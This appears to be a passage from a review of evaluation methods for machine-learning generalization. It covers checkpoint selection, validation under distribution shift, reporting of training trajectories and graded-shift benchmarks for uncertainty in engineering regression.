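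Csordás and colleagues recommend a separate validation set for generalization, with a harder test set. For a model trained on lists of up to 8 numbers, this could mean choosing the checkpoint by its results on lists of 16 and testing it on lists of 32 and 64. They also advise choosing by accuracy rather than loss, because on some datasets the OOD loss and the OOD accuracy rose together. This can happen when a model gets more answers right but becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes. For example, a model might at first get 60 of 100 answers right, with a loss of 0.3 each, and 40 wrong, with a loss of 2 each. Later, it gets 70 right, with a loss of 0.05 each, and 30 wrong, with a loss of 6 each. Its accuracy has risen by 10 points, but its average loss has also risen, from 0.98 to 1.84.

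A separate validation shift does not always help. Camposampiero and colleagues tested thousands of image models on combinations of properties that were absent from training. Selection methods designed for such combinations did no better than ordinary in-distribution validation. A validation shift is useful only if success on it predicts success on the test shift, and the inconsistent correlations between OOD tests in language models suggest that evaluators can't assume this.

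Recent length studies mostly keep the test data out of the choice. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* takes the checkpoint with the lowest in-distribution validation loss, and the earliest one if there is a tie. Yang and colleagues trained both of their models until in-distribution accuracy levelled off at 99% or more. Goo and colleagues decided to use the last checkpoint for their main results and reported the one with the lowest validation loss as a check. This check changed the order of the two networks:

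| Checkpoint | Standard network | With extra attention |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 69.2% | 70.8% |
| Lowest validation loss | 74.9% | 71.8% |

Both rules are legitimate because neither uses the test data. The average accuracies are so close that the outcome of the comparison depends on which rule is used.

### Reporting the whole training trajectory

He and Liu (2026), in *NSMA*, propose that evaluators test every saved checkpoint and plot the scores over training. They study video streaming, where a program must choose the picture quality every few seconds without knowing how fast the network will be. Researchers train such programs on recordings of network speed, select the checkpoint with the best training score and test it on recordings from other sources.

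He and Liu's evidence against this routine comes from two tests. In the first, the recordings had a different source, average speed and variance from the training data, and the learned programs kept their lead over RobustMPC, a method that follows hand-written rules. In the second, they reshuffled the training recordings, which changed only the order in time and not the average or variance, and the learned programs lost their lead. The programs had apparently relied on patterns in how network speed changes from moment to moment.

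He and Liu conclude that the checkpoint with the largest lead in training relies most on those patterns and is therefore a biased choice for a test of generalization. This is plausible, but the reshuffling test shows only that the lead depends on order in time. It does not show that this checkpoint depends on that order more than the others do. A direct test would compare the checkpoint's rank on the training recordings with its rank on the reshuffled ones.

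Accuracy trajectories are worth reporting regardless of this point. A curve can distinguish a model that holds its OOD accuracy from one that briefly reaches the same peak and then declines. It would also have shown that accuracy on COGS was still rising when the original study stopped training.

The protocol takes more computation because He and Liu run 300 episodes for every checkpoint in each environment. It also does not determine which checkpoint to deploy. For their summary figures, they average the last 15 evaluations. Other evaluators could commit to this rule before they see any test results.

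### Graded severity

The usefulness of in-distribution validation may depend on the size of the shift. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested this on seven engineering datasets with three levels of shift. The models predict an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. In one dataset, they predict the strength of concrete, and the shift is in its age.

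- For the random split, the researchers use only concrete up to 28 days old and divide it at random into training and test data.
- For the soft shift, both sets cover all ages, but older concrete is more likely to be in the test. A sample one standard deviation above the average age (on a logarithmic scale) has an 18% chance of being in the training data, and a sample one standard deviation below has an 82% chance.
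- For the hard shift, the models train on concrete up to 28 days old and are tested on older concrete.

The soft shift changes how often each age occurs, while the hard shift introduces ages that are absent from the training data. The two shifts also use different training data, so each needs its own in-distribution test for comparison.

The researchers tuned the models' settings using only data from the training distribution. They then checked whether the settings that improved validation results most also improved test results most. The table gives the rank correlation between the validation and test improvements across 280 combinations of method, dataset and seed. Coverage is the share of true values inside the predicted intervals, averaged over the datasets, for the 11 methods that always give an interval.

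| Rung | Coverage | Correlation between validation and test improvement | Tuned settings beat the defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 81% to 96% | 0.33 | 59% of cases |
| Soft shift | 81% to 94% | 0.40 | 58% of cases |
| Hard shift | 40% to 75% | 0.04 | 49% of cases |

In-distribution validation was modestly useful when the training data covered the test range, but not under the hard shift, where the correlation was near zero. Tuning still had large effects there, in both directions. For one method, the tuned settings made the interval score 419% worse on a ship-engine dataset and 60% better on a building-heating dataset.

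Coverage also needs a baseline, because an infinitely wide interval would always contain the true value. On the ship data, one method with its default settings covered every test point under the hard shift, but its intervals were twice as wide as the range of the target. Lawal and colleagues therefore also report the width of the intervals and the error of the central prediction.

They divide that error by the full range of the target, which makes datasets easier to compare. But the divisor is the same on every rung, so the score would rise as the correct answers became larger, even if the percentage error stayed constant.

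The same rung can be much harder on one dataset than on another. From the random split to the hard shift, the typical prediction error grew 1.4-fold on the power-plant data but 70-fold on the yacht data. The hard shifts also differ in kind. In two of the seven, the relation between inputs and answers changes while the inputs mostly stay in range. One of these introduces a new engine fault, and the other takes an air-quality sensor from autumn into winter. Average coverage was 81% on these two datasets and 46% on the other five.

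Lawal and colleagues used one cut-off and one strength of soft shift per dataset, and suggest varying both to produce a curve of results against shift severity. They also never tuned on shifted data, so we don't know whether validation on the soft shift would have found better settings for the hard one. An evaluator could test this easily with generated lists, by choosing settings on lists of 8, 12 and 16 numbers in turn and comparing how well each choice works on lists of 64.
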